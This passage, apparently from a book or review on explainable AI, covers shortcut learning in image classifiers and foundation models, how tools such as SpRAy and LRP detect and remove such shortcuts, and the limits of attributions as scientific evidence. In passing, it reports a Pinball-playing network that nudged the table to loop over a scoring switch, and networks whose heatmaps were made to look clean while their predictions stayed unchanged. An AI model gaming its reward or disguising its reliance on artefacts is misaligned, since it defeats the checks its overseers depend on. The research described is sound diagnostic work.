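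Test accuracy could not reveal the problem because the test images came from the same collection, where the tag also predicted horses. Suppose a test set has 100 photographs of horses, 20 of them with a tag. Classifier A recognises the animal in 80 of the photographs. Classifier B identifies the 20 tagged photographs by their tags and 60 of the others by the animal. Both find 80 horses, but if the tags were removed, A would still find 80 and B would find only 60.

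Other cases are less clearly faults. To recognise boats, the Fisher vector model relied mainly on the water below them. Water is a natural part of most scenes with boats, so this matters only if someone wants to recognise boats on land. Bach and colleagues measured such reliance on context by dividing the average relevance of the pixels outside an object's bounding box by the average inside it. The ratio was particularly high for boats and aeroplanes. It can show which classes to inspect, but not whether the model relies on a natural part of the scene, such as the sky, or on an artefact, such as a copyright tag.

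### Searching a whole dataset

Researchers found the tag by looking closely at individual heatmaps, which is impractical for a million images. Lapuschkin and colleagues automated part of the search with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy):

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Normalise the heatmaps, for example by scaling them to the same size, so that they are comparable.
3. Cluster them by linking each heatmap to the most similar ones and looking for groups with few links between them.
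4. Inspect images from each cluster and decide whether the feature they share is legitimate.

The third step uses the eigenvalues of a matrix called the graph Laplacian:

L = I − D^(−1/2) · A · D^(−1/2)

Here A contains the similarities between different heatmaps, D is a diagonal matrix of A's row sums, and I is the identity matrix. The number of eigenvalues at or near zero indicates the number of groups. Suppose there are four heatmaps. The first two resemble each other, as do the last two, but the pairs have nothing in common. The eigenvalues are then 0, 0, 2 and 2, which indicates two groups. If all four were equally similar, the eigenvalues would be 0, 4/3, 4/3 and 4/3, which indicates one group.

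For the Fisher vector model, SpRAy found four strategies for recognising horses. One cluster showed a horse and rider, another showed hurdles and other riding equipment, and two showed the tag, one in portrait images and the other in landscape images.

SpRAy also found a shortcut in the deep network. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had padded the edges of the photographs. In pictures of aeroplanes the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding strongly affected the output. The researchers had missed the shortcut when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye.

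In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019) extended the method to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They ranked the classes by a separability score, which is high when the clusters are compact and far apart, and inspected the most suspicious ones. For VGG-16, they found a watermark in the bottom left corner of some "garbage truck" images, Chinese characters across pictures of cartons, a grey border around pictures of mountain bikes, and mannequin heads in pictures of stoles.

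But a separate cluster isn't necessarily a fault. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained men's bare upper bodies, which often appear with swimming trunks but shouldn't count as evidence for them. Anders and colleagues also checked the ranking by hand on 103 classes. A high score was a strong sign of an artefact, but not all of the 20 lowest-scoring classes were free of artefacts.

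The garbage truck case is weaker evidence of a harmful fault than the horse case. When Anders and colleagues added the watermark to every validation image, the network's accuracy hardly changed. Samek and colleagues note that the watermark occurs only in the training images, so relying on it could lower the test score instead of inflating it. The heatmaps correctly highlighted the watermark, but measuring its effect on the network required an intervention.

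Some faults come from the task rather than the images. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a network that played the video game Pinball better than people do. Its heatmaps did not highlight the flippers. To maximise its score, the network had learned to nudge the table so that the ball rolled back and forth over a scoring switch indefinitely. A real pinball machine would stop this by ending the turn.

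### A shortcut that returned in another form

Samek and colleagues describe what can happen when a developer tries to correct a shortcut. They took a VGG-16 network pretrained on ImageNet and trained it to sort the 26,580 face photographs of the Adience dataset into eight age groups. It chose the correct age group for 56.5 per cent of the test images and was at most one group off for 90.0 per cent.

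LRP showed that a broad smile counted as evidence against the age group "60+". The developers blamed the dataset, in which some age groups are much larger than others, and suspected that it contained too few smiling older people. So they added a second round of pretraining on about 260,000 photographs of celebrities, chosen to balance the ages. They assumed that older people would smile more often in these photographs because many were taken at public events.

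Accuracy rose to 63.0 per cent, and 96.0 per cent of predictions were at most one age group off. In the example heatmaps, smiling no longer counted against "60+", but the network now seemed to use glasses as evidence that a man was old. Samek and colleagues recommend repeating the cycle of inspection and correction until only meaningful facial features remain.

The example doesn't show how much the smile shortcut had worsened the network's predictions. A quarter of a million additional faces would probably have improved the network anyway, and the heatmaps shown cover only a woman and three pictures of one man. A stronger test would compare predictions for many people photographed both smiling and not smiling.

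### Faults inherited from foundation models

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, and reuse its internal representations. A shortcut in such a model can affect every system built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for shortcuts in models trained without task-specific labels.

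They first built a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP, a version of the image-and-text model CLIP adapted to radiology. The detector's balanced accuracy was 88.6 per cent. The chest X-rays came from an older collection and a newer, more varied one that contained all the COVID-19 cases. The detector made no errors on the older collection, but it wrongly flagged 40 per cent of the COVID-free images in the newer one.

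BiLRP, which extends LRP to explain similarity, showed that PubMedCLIP treated pairs of COVID-19 images as similar because both had text printed on them. This would explain the false alarms if COVID-free images from the same source had similar text. The 40 per cent figure is uncertain because it comes from only 25 test images. Comparing accuracy by source would also have exposed the problem but, unlike BiLRP, would have required knowing where each image came from.

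Kauffmann and colleagues then tested three general image models and an ordinary network trained with labels. They added a logo to every truck image, and for fish they kept only images that also showed people, with the classes rebalanced:

| Model | Trucks, original | Trucks with logo | Fish, original | Fish with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 85.0% | 80.5% | 86.5% | 83.8% |
| SimCLR | 74.8% | 74.5% | 82.2% | 78.6% |
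| Barlow Twins | 80.2% | 80.2% | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | 83.8% | 83.2% | 86.2% | 84.2% |

The pattern follows from how the models learned. CLIP learns to match pictures to their captions, and text in a picture helps it do this. SimCLR and Barlow Twins learn to recognise that two crops come from the same photograph, and a person in the middle is often enough to match them. The network trained with labels lost only 0.6 percentage points when the logo appeared, which agrees with the small effect of the garbage truck watermark on VGG-16. An artefact that barely affects one model can therefore substantially reduce another's performance.

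The last example was D2Neighbors, a detector of manufacturing defects that compares a photograph of a product with photographs of flawless ones. Its pixel heatmaps mostly marked the actual defect, with some relevance scattered over the background. The researchers also split the relevance by frequency and found that the background part came from very fine detail. They then switched to a method of shrinking the photographs that smooths such detail away. The share of defects the detector missed rose from 4 to 26 per cent, although the image quality had improved.

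*The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found that every detector it examined relied on the wrong features in at least some cases. The detectors did this in different ways, and combining several of them reduced the problem.

### Removing a shortcut

The simplest remedy is to delete the affected images and train again, but this also discards any useful information in them. Anders and colleagues instead add the artefact to images of other classes and continue training, so that the artefact no longer predicts any one class.

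Such a repair is difficult to evaluate, because removing a shortcut that also works in the test set can lower the test score. Anders and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on ordinary images and again with the artefact in every image. In one experiment they coloured a fifth of the training images of a single handwritten digit, and repeated this for each of the ten digits. The networks were about 99 per cent accurate on ordinary test images, but some fell to around 10 per cent when every image had the colour. After the repair, all the networks did nearly as well on coloured images as on ordinary ones.

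On ImageNet images with a jigsaw pattern, accuracy collapsed without the repair and recovered to about 50 per cent with it. The repair made almost no difference for the garbage truck watermark, which had lowered accuracy only slightly. It did not visibly reduce accuracy on ordinary images in either case.

Complex artefacts such as mannequin heads are hard to paste into a picture, so Anders and colleagues found a direction in the network's activations that represented the artefact, as TCAV does for concepts, and added it during training. Accuracy with the artefact present then came close to accuracy on ordinary images. However, they simulated the artefact in the test by adding the same direction, so a poorly chosen direction could also have produced a good result. This may have happened with a coloured pattern on ocarinas, where the heatmaps showed that the network still used parts of the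 pattern.

Another approach changes the training objective to penalise relevance in places where there shouldn't be any. In its simplest form, the network minimises

prediction error + λ · Σ_i m_i · R_i²

where m_i is 1 for pixels that a person has marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. This requires someone to mark the pixels. It also gives the network an incentive to produce a clean heatmap, which isn't the same as ignoring the artefact. The manipulated networks described earlier had acceptable heatmaps and unchanged predictions. Anders and colleagues therefore warn that such penalties offer no general guarantee, and a developer still has to check the result by adding and removing the artefact.

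It is also possible to remove the responsible direction without retraining. If v is the artefact's direction, with length 1, and z is the average activation of clean images, the projection replaces the activations a with

a′ = a − [v · (a − z)] · v

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and z = (2, 1). An image with the artefact has activations (3, 4), which lie 3 units further along v than z does. The projection subtracts 3·v and leaves (1.2, 1.6). It also removes variation along v that the artefact didn't cause. A clean image with activations (2.6, 1.8) becomes (2, 1), so if its extra unit along v came from the wheels of a truck, the projection removes that evidence too.

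Pruning removes whole components. Kauffmann and colleagues switched off the feature maps in an early layer of CLIP that responded most strongly to text. For the defect detectors, they blurred the images before the model received them. The second and third rows below give the F1 score, which combines the share of defects found with the share of alarms that are correct:

| Model | Original images | Changed images | Changed images after repair |
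|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, logo added to trucks | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| D2Neighbors, smoother resizing | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| PatchCore, smoother resizing | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

None of the repaired models did worse on the original images. Repairing the foundation model also saves developers from having to correct each system built on it. But the CLIP test covered only trucks. A model that responds less to text may do worse at tasks where the text matters, such as identifying a shop from its sign. Blurring could also hide very fine scratches.

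### Tests with planted shortcuts

The cases so far are successes, so they don't show how often a search for shortcuts fails. The experiment with coloured digits provides some evidence, because the researchers knew which images contained the shortcut. SpRAy separated the coloured images from the others for most digits whose networks had learned the colour. It failed to do so for the digit 8, even though the network for that digit often mistook coloured images of other digits for an 8.

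Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, ran a broader test with X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. As a shortcut, they planted a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background in the training images of one class. To confirm that a network relied on the shortcut, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes and required more than 85 per cent of them to switch to the class with the shortcut. In normal networks trained for comparison, fewer than 10 per cent switched.

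The tests covered the gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backprop, TCAV and a method that ranks training images by their influence on a prediction. The attribution methods could reveal a tag or stripes if the tester already knew what to look for and explained an image that contained them. They were less effective for the blurred background. Their heatmaps also suggested reliance on a shortcut in networks that didn't use it.

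When the shortcut was unknown, none of the methods detected it reliably. Adebayo and colleagues tested this by comparing explanations from normal and faulty networks on images without the shortcut. This is a hard test for heatmaps, since they cannot highlight a tag that isn't there, but a hospital faces the same problem when it receives a finished model and has only its own X-rays to check it with.

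They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. They warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. No type of explanation helped the unwarned participants identify the faulty models. Among those who were warned, only TCAV helped, and only for visible shortcuts.

The tests did not include LRP or a search through clusters of heatmaps. SpRAy has an advantage over a user with a few clean images because it can search the training data, where the artefact occurs many times. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion. It argues that some explanations may be able to reveal unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare types of explanation on this task. But a person still has to recognise that a cluster or a highlighted region is a problem, which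 in medicine may take a specialist.

Shortcuts spread over the whole image are the hardest to recognise. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network that was meant to detect hip fractures but relied on the type of scanner. A scanner can affect the contrast or noise of every pixel, so a heatmap might highlight the hip whether the network had detected a fracture or the type of scanner. Samek and colleagues acknowledge that a correct strategy and a wrong one can produce the same explanation. A plausible heatmap is therefore only weak evidence that a model is sound.

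## What have explanations contributed to medicine and science?

Scientists usually explain a network to learn about tumours, brains or the climate rather than about the network itself. Most often, their explanations have confirmed that a model relies on features experts already considered important. Some have suggested new hypotheses, and researchers have later found independent evidence for a few of these.

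*Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology*, a review of drug discovery, warns against treating these outcomes as interchangeable. It grades evidence from A to G, where A is an explanation alone, B is agreement with outside knowledge, C to E are experiments, and F and G are evidence from people. One of its examples is TxGNN, a system that suggests new uses for existing drugs and explains each suggestion with a chain of linked medical facts. Its developers compared these chains with medical evidence and ran a small user study. The results support the chains' usefulness, but neither check was a laboratory test. According to the review, experiments confirming mechanisms proposed by such explanations are still uncommon.

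### Agreement with existing knowledge

In pathology, the data are usually microscope images of tissue. In an early application, researchers trained a bag-of-words classifier to recognise tissue types and used LRP to find the pixels that indicated cancer. They made separate heatmaps for cancer cells, lymphocytes (a type of immune cell) and connective tissue, and combined them into one red, green and blue image. The result resembles a fluorescence image, which requires a laboratory to dye each cell type. Researchers can also use the heatmaps to count lymphocytes. The heatmaps agreed with what pathologists know about tissue, but dyeing the same slice would provide stronger evidence because it identifies the cells without the model.

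Pathologists still use explanations mainly to check models. *Artificial intelligence in genitourinary pathology* describes how they verify that a model relies on malignant glands and not on signs of which hospital prepared the slide. Žigutytė, Lenz and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, generate counterfactual images instead of heatmaps, though these images still describe the model rather than the disease.

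Neuroscientists have used LRP to explain networks that decode brain activity. One network used EEG recordings, which measure electrical activity at the scalp, to tell which movement a person was imagining, and was about as accurate as established linear methods. LRP highlighted the sensorimotor cortex on the opposite side of the brain from the imagined movement, where neuroscientists expect the signal. Another network, DeepLight, identifies a person's mental state from brain scans. It was more accurate than the usual linear methods, and LRP highlighted regions that earlier research had linked to those states.

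Both results confirm existing knowledge. LRP adds an explanation for each trial or scan, while conventional methods show averages. But published averages can't confirm the details of a single trial, so these individual explanations have the least support.

Conservation also complicates comparisons between people. *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* used LRP to explain networks that estimate a person's age from a brain scan. The relevance adds up to the estimated age, however many voxels (three-dimensional pixels) the brain fills. If two people are both estimated to be 60, but one brain fills 1 million voxels and the other 1.2 million, the smaller brain has 20 per cent more relevance per voxel. A researcher could mistake this for a biological difference, so the study adjusted the relevance for brain size.

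*Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Neuroimaging of Alzheimer's Disease* describes a comparison by Pohl and colleagues in which a composite of LRP rules concentrated relevance on the expected brain regions more than a single rule did. This is evidence that the composite's explanations are plausible. The review also says that LRP has an exact mathematical derivation, which overstates what deep Taylor decomposition provides for deep networks.

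In chemistry, explanations of a network that predicts whether a molecule causes mutations highlighted groups of atoms that chemists already knew to interact with DNA. Single neurons in the network also responded to pharmacophores, the arrangements of atoms that let a drug bind to its target. *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* counts such findings as agreement with past knowledge.

Text has the advantage that anyone can read the features. *What is relevant in a text document?* used LRP to explain a network that sorts newsgroup posts by topic. The researchers added up the relevance within each word's embedding to get one value per word. They then compiled the most relevant words for each topic and summarised each document as

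d = Σ_t R_t · x_t

where x_t is the embedding of word t and R_t is the word's relevance. The summary therefore depends mostly on the words that determined the topic. An older word-count classifier was about as accurate as the network, but its relevances captured the content of the documents less well by the researchers' own measure.

A historian could search an archive the same way, for example by training a classifier to date letters and listing the words typical of each decade. But the list might include headings added by a later cataloguer or errors from the text-recognition software. The historian would have to check the documents to see whether a word reflects a change in the language or in how someone processed the archive.

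### Climate data with known answers

Explanations of networks trained on real weather data have also mostly pointed to familiar features. For example, a network that predicts radar measurements from satellite images relied on the edge of a cloud and on a bright spot where the cloud was dense. But researchers can't check an explanation against expert knowledge when the experts don't know the answer.

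Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, therefore built an artificial climate problem with a known answer:

1. They generated a million maps of sea surface temperature with 458 grid points each. The values are deviations from the seasonal average, and nearby points are correlated as in real observations.
2. They gave each point i its own function C_i, made of straight pieces with five break points, and defined the regional climate as the sum y = Σ_i C_i(x_i). The true contribution of each point is then C_i(x_i).
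3. They trained a network with six hidden layers on 900,000 of the maps.
4. They explained its predictions for the other 100,000 maps and compared the attributions with the true contributions.

The network accounted for slightly more than 99 per cent of the variation in y, compared with 65 per cent for a linear regression. The average correlations between attribution and truth were:

| Model and method | Correlation |
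|---|---|
| Network: gradient, SmoothGrad | about 0 |
| Network: gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion, LRP-0 | about 0.8 |
| Linear regression: gradient times input | about 0.55 |

The alpha-beta rule with α = 1 gave every grid point the sign of the prediction. In one climate heatmap, it marked the whole Atlantic as raising the output, although the Atlantic lowered it. A companion benchmark for convolutional networks, *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022), also tests whether explanations get the sign right. Its images contain circles and squares, and each shape counts for one class and against the other.

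The temperature benchmark is an easy test because its features don't interact, and several methods agree on such functions. Yet it shows a problem for science, which is that a network can predict almost perfectly without learning the true effect of each input. If the network had learned the function exactly, occlusion would recover the true contributions exactly, because setting grid point i to zero lowers the sum by C_i(x_i). The correlation is 0.8 instead of 1, so the error must come from the network. Neighbouring points have similar temperatures, so the network can probably assign part of one point's effect to another without losing much accuracy.

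Real data would make this worse. A million monthly maps correspond to about 83,000 years of observations, far more than any climate record. A century of data gives a network only 1,200 monthly maps to learn which part of the ocean matters.

### Age, sex and mortality

Interactions are common in medicine, but the climate benchmark leaves them out. In *Explainable AI for Trees*, Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019) studied 14,407 people who took part in a US health survey between 1971 and 1974. The data covered 79 features for each person and included 4,785 deaths before 1992. Their model summed the outputs of thousands of small decision trees to predict each person's risk of death, and they explained it with a fast method for calculating exact Shapley values for trees.

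As expected, the attributions showed that risk rises with age. But people of the same age received different attributions for age, because the single number given to each feature combines the effect of age alone with its interaction with sex.

The following invented risk scores show how this happens. Suppose half of the people are women and half are 60, with the same mix of ages in both sexes, so the average score is 2. The Shapley values divide the difference between each person's score and this average:

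| Person | Risk score | Shapley value of age | Shapley value of sex | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, 30 | 0 | −1.25 | −0.75 | +0.5 |
| Man, 30 | 1 | −1.75 | +0.75 | −0.5 |
| Woman, 60 | 2 | +1.25 | −1.25 | −0.5 |
| Man, 60 | 5 | +1.75 | +1.25 | +0.5 |

Being 60 has a main effect of +1.5 for both sexes. Adding half of the interaction gives age an attribution of 1.25 for the woman and 1.75 for the man. SHAP interaction values separate the main effects from the interaction, so a reader can see why the two attributions for age differ.

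However, interaction values are easy to misread. At 30, the man has a higher risk than the woman, even though his interaction is negative and hers is positive. The interaction shows only that the gap between the sexes is smaller than average at that age. In the real data too, being male raised the predicted risk at every age, and the gap was widest at 60.

Lundberg and colleagues found a similar interaction for blood pressure. A reading of 180 raised the predicted risk more for younger people than for older ones.

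The overall effects of age and blood pressure confirm existing medical knowledge, while the gap between men and women at 60 suggests a hypothesis. Lundberg and colleagues consider it plausible that more men than women die of heart disease around that age. But everyone took the survey at about the same time, so the 60-year-olds were all born shortly before the First World War. The gap could come from something particular to that generation, such as its smoking habits, rather than from age. Data on people born later would test this. The 79 features also form 3,081 pairs, some of which will seem to interact by chance.

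### Hypotheses from cancer records

*Decoding pan-cancer treatment outcomes using multimodal real-world data and explainable artificial intelligence* (Keyl, Keyl et al., 2025) applied LRP to a much larger medical dataset. The team, which included three of LRP's developers, trained a network on data from 15,726 patients with 38 types of cancer at a hospital in Essen. The network's 350 input features included laboratory tests, diagnoses, mutations and measurements of muscle and fat from scans.

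The network's concordance index for survival was 0.762. The index is roughly the share of pairs of patients in which the one with the higher predicted risk dies first, so guessing would give 0.5. For patients with a recorded tumour stage, the network averaged 0.75 within each type of cancer, compared with 0.56 for stage alone.

LRP then divided each patient's predicted risk among the features. The 114 most important features accounted for 90 per cent of the relevance. Many were familiar, such as signs of inflammation and the spread of the cancer to other organs. Others suggested hypotheses. The thyroid hormone fT3 ranked second, and Keyl and colleagues think doctors may underestimate its importance. A high level of C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, raised the predicted risk more in patients with few blood platelets. Keyl and colleagues say that nobody had described this exact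 interaction before.

They repeated the analysis with 3,288 lung cancer patients from US clinics. For features recorded in both datasets, the average effects had a correlation of 0.9. The correlation for interactions was 0.59, and its p-value of 0.021 implies that they could compare only about 15 interactions. Most of the 1,373 significant interactions they had found in Essen are therefore still supported by data from just one hospital.

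The average effects also agreed closely with those from a standard survival regression, with correlations of 0.85 to 0.97. This agreement makes the results more credible, but a conventional analysis would have found much the same average effects. LRP's main contribution is to show how a feature's effect varies between patients, and this variation has the least independent evidence.

### Findings with independent support

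The best example of an explanation that led to a tested finding comes from the search for antibiotics, though it didn't use LRP. The review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* describes how Wong and colleagues trained graph neural networks on molecules and searched for the parts of each molecule that accounted for its predicted activity. They used Monte Carlo tree search to look for a small fragment of each molecule that the networks still predicted to be active. This method tries many ways of cutting a molecule down and concentrates on the most promising ones.

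These fragments led to a new structural class of compounds that act against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, including MRSA. The compounds also worked in infected mice. The explanation led to a hypothesis about which structure matters, and experiments that did not rely on the network then supported that hypothesis.

But the explanation didn't reveal how the compounds kill bacteria, because a fragment that predicts activity can't establish a mechanism. The Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates* reports strong evidence that the compounds disrupt the proton gradient across the bacterial membrane, which cells need to produce energy.

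Discoveries don't always require an explanation. Researchers found halicin, an earlier antibiotic candidate, with a network they had not explained. The evidence supports the claim that explanations can direct chemists to a whole class of compounds instead of a single one. *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* makes a broader claim than this evidence supports, calling the move to explainable models a pivotal step towards clinical use.

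Testing a model's predictions is also different from testing its explanation. *Evaluation of an adapted relative growth method by MALDI-TOF MS* used LRP to show which parts of a bacterial sample's mass spectrum, a profile of its molecules by mass, led a network to predict antibiotic resistance. The researchers then tested the system prospectively, on new samples as they came in. Accurate predictions in such a trial would show that the system works, but not that the molecules in the highlighted parts cause resistance.

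Some confirmed findings are about the data rather than nature. Using records of 147,000 hospital procedures, Lundberg and colleagues explained the errors of a model that predicts how long procedures take. The contribution of general anaesthesia to the error rose suddenly and briefly. They traced the rise to an unnoticed, temporary fault in the configuration of the hospital's electronic records.

### From attribution to cause

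Training optimizes a network for accurate predictions, so the network uses any feature that improves them. The feature may cause the outcome, result from it, or share a cause with it. A faithful attribution shows that the network used the feature, but not which of these relationships holds. The feature may not even be associated with the outcome, since a network can use a suppressor variable only to cancel noise in other features.

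In the cancer study, the network treated a diagnosis of gastritis, an inflammation of the stomach lining, as a sign of a better outcome. Keyl and colleagues suggest that doctors may record such a minor condition mostly when the patient has no acute, life-threatening problem. They don't believe that gastritis itself helps patients.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose that gastritis has no effect on survival, but doctors record it more often in patients who are less ill:

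| Patients | Gastritis recorded | Deaths with it recorded | Deaths without it recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 severely ill | 10 | 6 of 10 (60%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| 100 less ill | 40 | 8 of 40 (20%) | 12 of 60 (20%) |
| All 200 | 50 | 14 of 50 (28%) | 66 of 150 (44%) |

Within each group, patients with and without a gastritis diagnosis die at the same rate. Across all patients, 28 per cent of those with the diagnosis die, compared with 44 per cent of those without it. A network that has no information about how ill the patients are will correctly use gastritis to lower the predicted risk. Data from another hospital with the same recording habits would reproduce the result, so replication alone can't rule out recording habits as the cause.

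Treatments are especially hard to judge this way, because doctors choose them according to the patient's condition. CRP may predict death because a more aggressive cancer causes more inflammation. If so, a drug that lowers CRP without affecting the cancer might not help.

The model itself can introduce errors. Lundberg and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended only on age and body mass index. Once the relationship was moderately curved, a linear model also gave weight to irrelevant features because it fit the curve poorly. A researcher who explained that model faithfully would have reported those features as risk factors, although they had no effect on the outcome.

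Before claiming a discovery, a researcher therefore has to add several kinds of evidence:

1. **Check the model and the attribution.** The model should predict well on data from elsewhere, and the attribution should pass tests of faithfulness. The result should also survive retraining, because equally accurate networks can rely on different features.
2. **State the hypothesis and test it on new data.** The researcher should specify the feature, the direction of its effect and any interaction in advance, and then test them with ordinary statistics. Otherwise, a search through thousands of pairs will produce some striking results by chance.
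3. **Look for other explanations.** For gastritis, this means comparing patients who are equally ill. It requires knowledge of how doctors collected the data, which an attribution doesn't contain.
4. **Change the suspected cause.** Chemists can remove a fragment from a molecule and test the new compound. In medicine, the strongest evidence usually comes from a randomised trial, and Keyl and colleagues expect their method to suggest hypotheses for trials rather than replace them. Climate scientists can't run a trial on the ocean, but they can change the temperature of one region in a physical simulation and see whether the weather elsewhere responds as the attribution suggests.
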